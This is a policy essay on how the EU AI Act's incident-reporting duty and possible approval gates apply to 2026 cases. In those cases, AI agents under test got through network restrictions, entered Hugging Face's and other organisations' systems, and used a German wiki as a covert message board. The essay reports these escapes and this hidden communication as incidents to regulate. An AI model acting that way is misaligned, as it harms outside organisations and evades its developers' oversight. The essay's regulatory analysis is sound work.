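Several pressures could have contributed to that decision. Earlier in September, an OpenAI agent had got through network restrictions during training, and a Commission spokesman had mentioned a possible recall. OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House accord the day after the report appeared. The test results alone would have been a good reason to wait, but the report doesn't show how much each of the other pressures mattered.

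### How much the restraint proves

Fear of lawsuits could have influenced all three decisions. A company that has documented a model's ability to break into well-protected systems would struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen an attack, so it has a reason to restrict the model. The July incidents made such a lawsuit easier to imagine. The companies' published explanations emphasise capabilities and safeguards, but a company has little reason to say that it fears being sued.

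These decisions show that developers sometimes hold back without an order from a regulator, but not that Article 55 caused the restraint or that the companies would have behaved the same way without any threat from governments. Three decisions by two companies are also weak evidence about the other providers.

The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears about restraint mainly when a company announces it or someone leaks it, and is less likely to hear about a model that a company released after a weak assessment. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell can also be good advertising, because it signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful.

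All three cases involved hacking or agents that exceeded their authority. An accident of that kind could quickly damage a company's customers, reputation and computers, so the company's commercial interests partly match the public's. Those interests would match less well for large-scale manipulation, which could be profitable and take years to detect. The record doesn't show whether a company would give up a launch to prevent such manipulation.

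### Harm during testing

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered Hugging Face's systems, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that Europe had learned of the OpenAI case "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. He also cited the case when he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

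Commission officials disagreed, saying on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. If so, Benifei was wrong about the Commission, though he may have been speaking for Parliament or the public.

His complaint still points to a real problem. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, published by the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small European technology companies, notes that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, but it didn't know whose models were involved until OpenAI came forward. Soares quotes the association's criticism that Europe's response had been "silence".

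### Whether the companies had to report

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applied to the Hugging Face case. They dispute whether the duty covers a model under test and whether the incident was serious enough.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the case probably falls outside the duty. He relies on the exemption for pre-market testing in Article 2(8), because one of the models was unreleased and the test was internal. He sees this as a structural gap, since companies do their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts it with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and certified operations.

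But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the Digital SME Alliance points out that this model was already available in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties for at least one of the models. This is a strong objection to treating the whole incident as pre-market testing, though it wouldn't apply if only unreleased models were involved. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) likewise conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future ones may not be.

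The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. It planned to judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't give companies enough legal certainty. He wanted the Commission to clarify the exemption and thought the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that an agent operating in the real world can't fall into a "regulatory black hole" just because it began as an experiment.

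Article 2(8) gives Uuk some support, because its exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase more naturally describes a trial a company has planned, so a court might not apply it to an escape. Courts have also yet to uphold the Commission's later position on escaped models.

The second difficulty is the word "serious". The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, which seems the most relevant category for a break-in. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The definition also refers to malfunctions of an AI system, while Article 55 applies to models.

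OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies a reason to report doubtful cases too.

It is less clear whether OpenAI reported other incidents. Between May and July its agents used a German wiki for developers as a message board, and outside researchers made this public. On 7 September ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quoted the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as confirming that OpenAI had submitted an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, also connects the report to this case. But Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI hadn't reported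 the wiki incident.

Regnier may have been referring to the earlier report about Hugging Face. He declined to say when the Commission had received the report. The date would help settle the question, and would show whether OpenAI had acted without undue delay. According to The Next Web, signatories to the Code have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

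In another case, researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claims of an attempted attack. Euractiv inferred that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

American state laws may be narrower still. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and they think the Hugging Face case fits none of those three. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show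 a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the case clearly meets all of these conditions. They object that a company or regulator often has to investigate to establish such facts, and that a report is supposed to start that investigation.

### Where a gate would have to stand

Requiring approval before release probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A regulator would have had no release to refuse for the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol had already gone through something close to an approval step in the United States, but that step covered customers' access to the model, not OpenAI's own testing of it.

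A release gate could still have had an indirect effect. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's approval for its next model, it would have had a strong commercial reason to show that it could test models safely. The regulator could also have made secure testing a condition of approval. But this would have worked only if the regulator examined the company's internal systems as well as the finished model.

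A gate that considered only the finished model might even increase the danger, because companies would have to do more testing to pass it. Suppose that Tarn, the invented company, tests a model for eight weeks, with a 1% chance each week that the model escapes. The chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 8%

If a regulator demands four more weeks of tests, the total chance rises to about 11%. If Tarn improves its test environment and reduces the weekly chance to 0.1%, the total over all 12 weeks is only about 1%. The regulator would therefore have to check the test environment before Tarn began the extra tests.

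An approval step would have to come before a company tests or uses a dangerous model in a way that could affect other people's systems to cover incidents like those in July. Salvador's certification process has an approval step before training, while Measure 4.2 of the Code leaves decisions at this stage to the provider. Making approval compulsory at this stage would almost certainly require amending the Act because of its exemption for testing.

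A slow approval process for tests could delay the discovery of a serious flaw, since companies test models partly to find out whether they are dangerous. Officials would also have to decide which tests needed permission before anyone knew exactly what the model could do. If only tests of dangerous abilities needed approval, companies might run fewer of them unless the law also required a minimum amount of testing.

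Less restrictive rules could cover the same stage. Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports on unreleased models, which wouldn't depend on a launch date and would give companies less reason to rush an assessment before a release. They also want investigators to be able to demand details after an incident. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to remain able to slow them down or shut them off. That could limit the damage from an escape if somebody noticed it in time.

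None of these rules would replace a check at release, because controls on testing can't stop customers from misusing a model later. An approval regime meant to prevent both kinds of harm would need one decision before dangerous testing or internal use and another before release.
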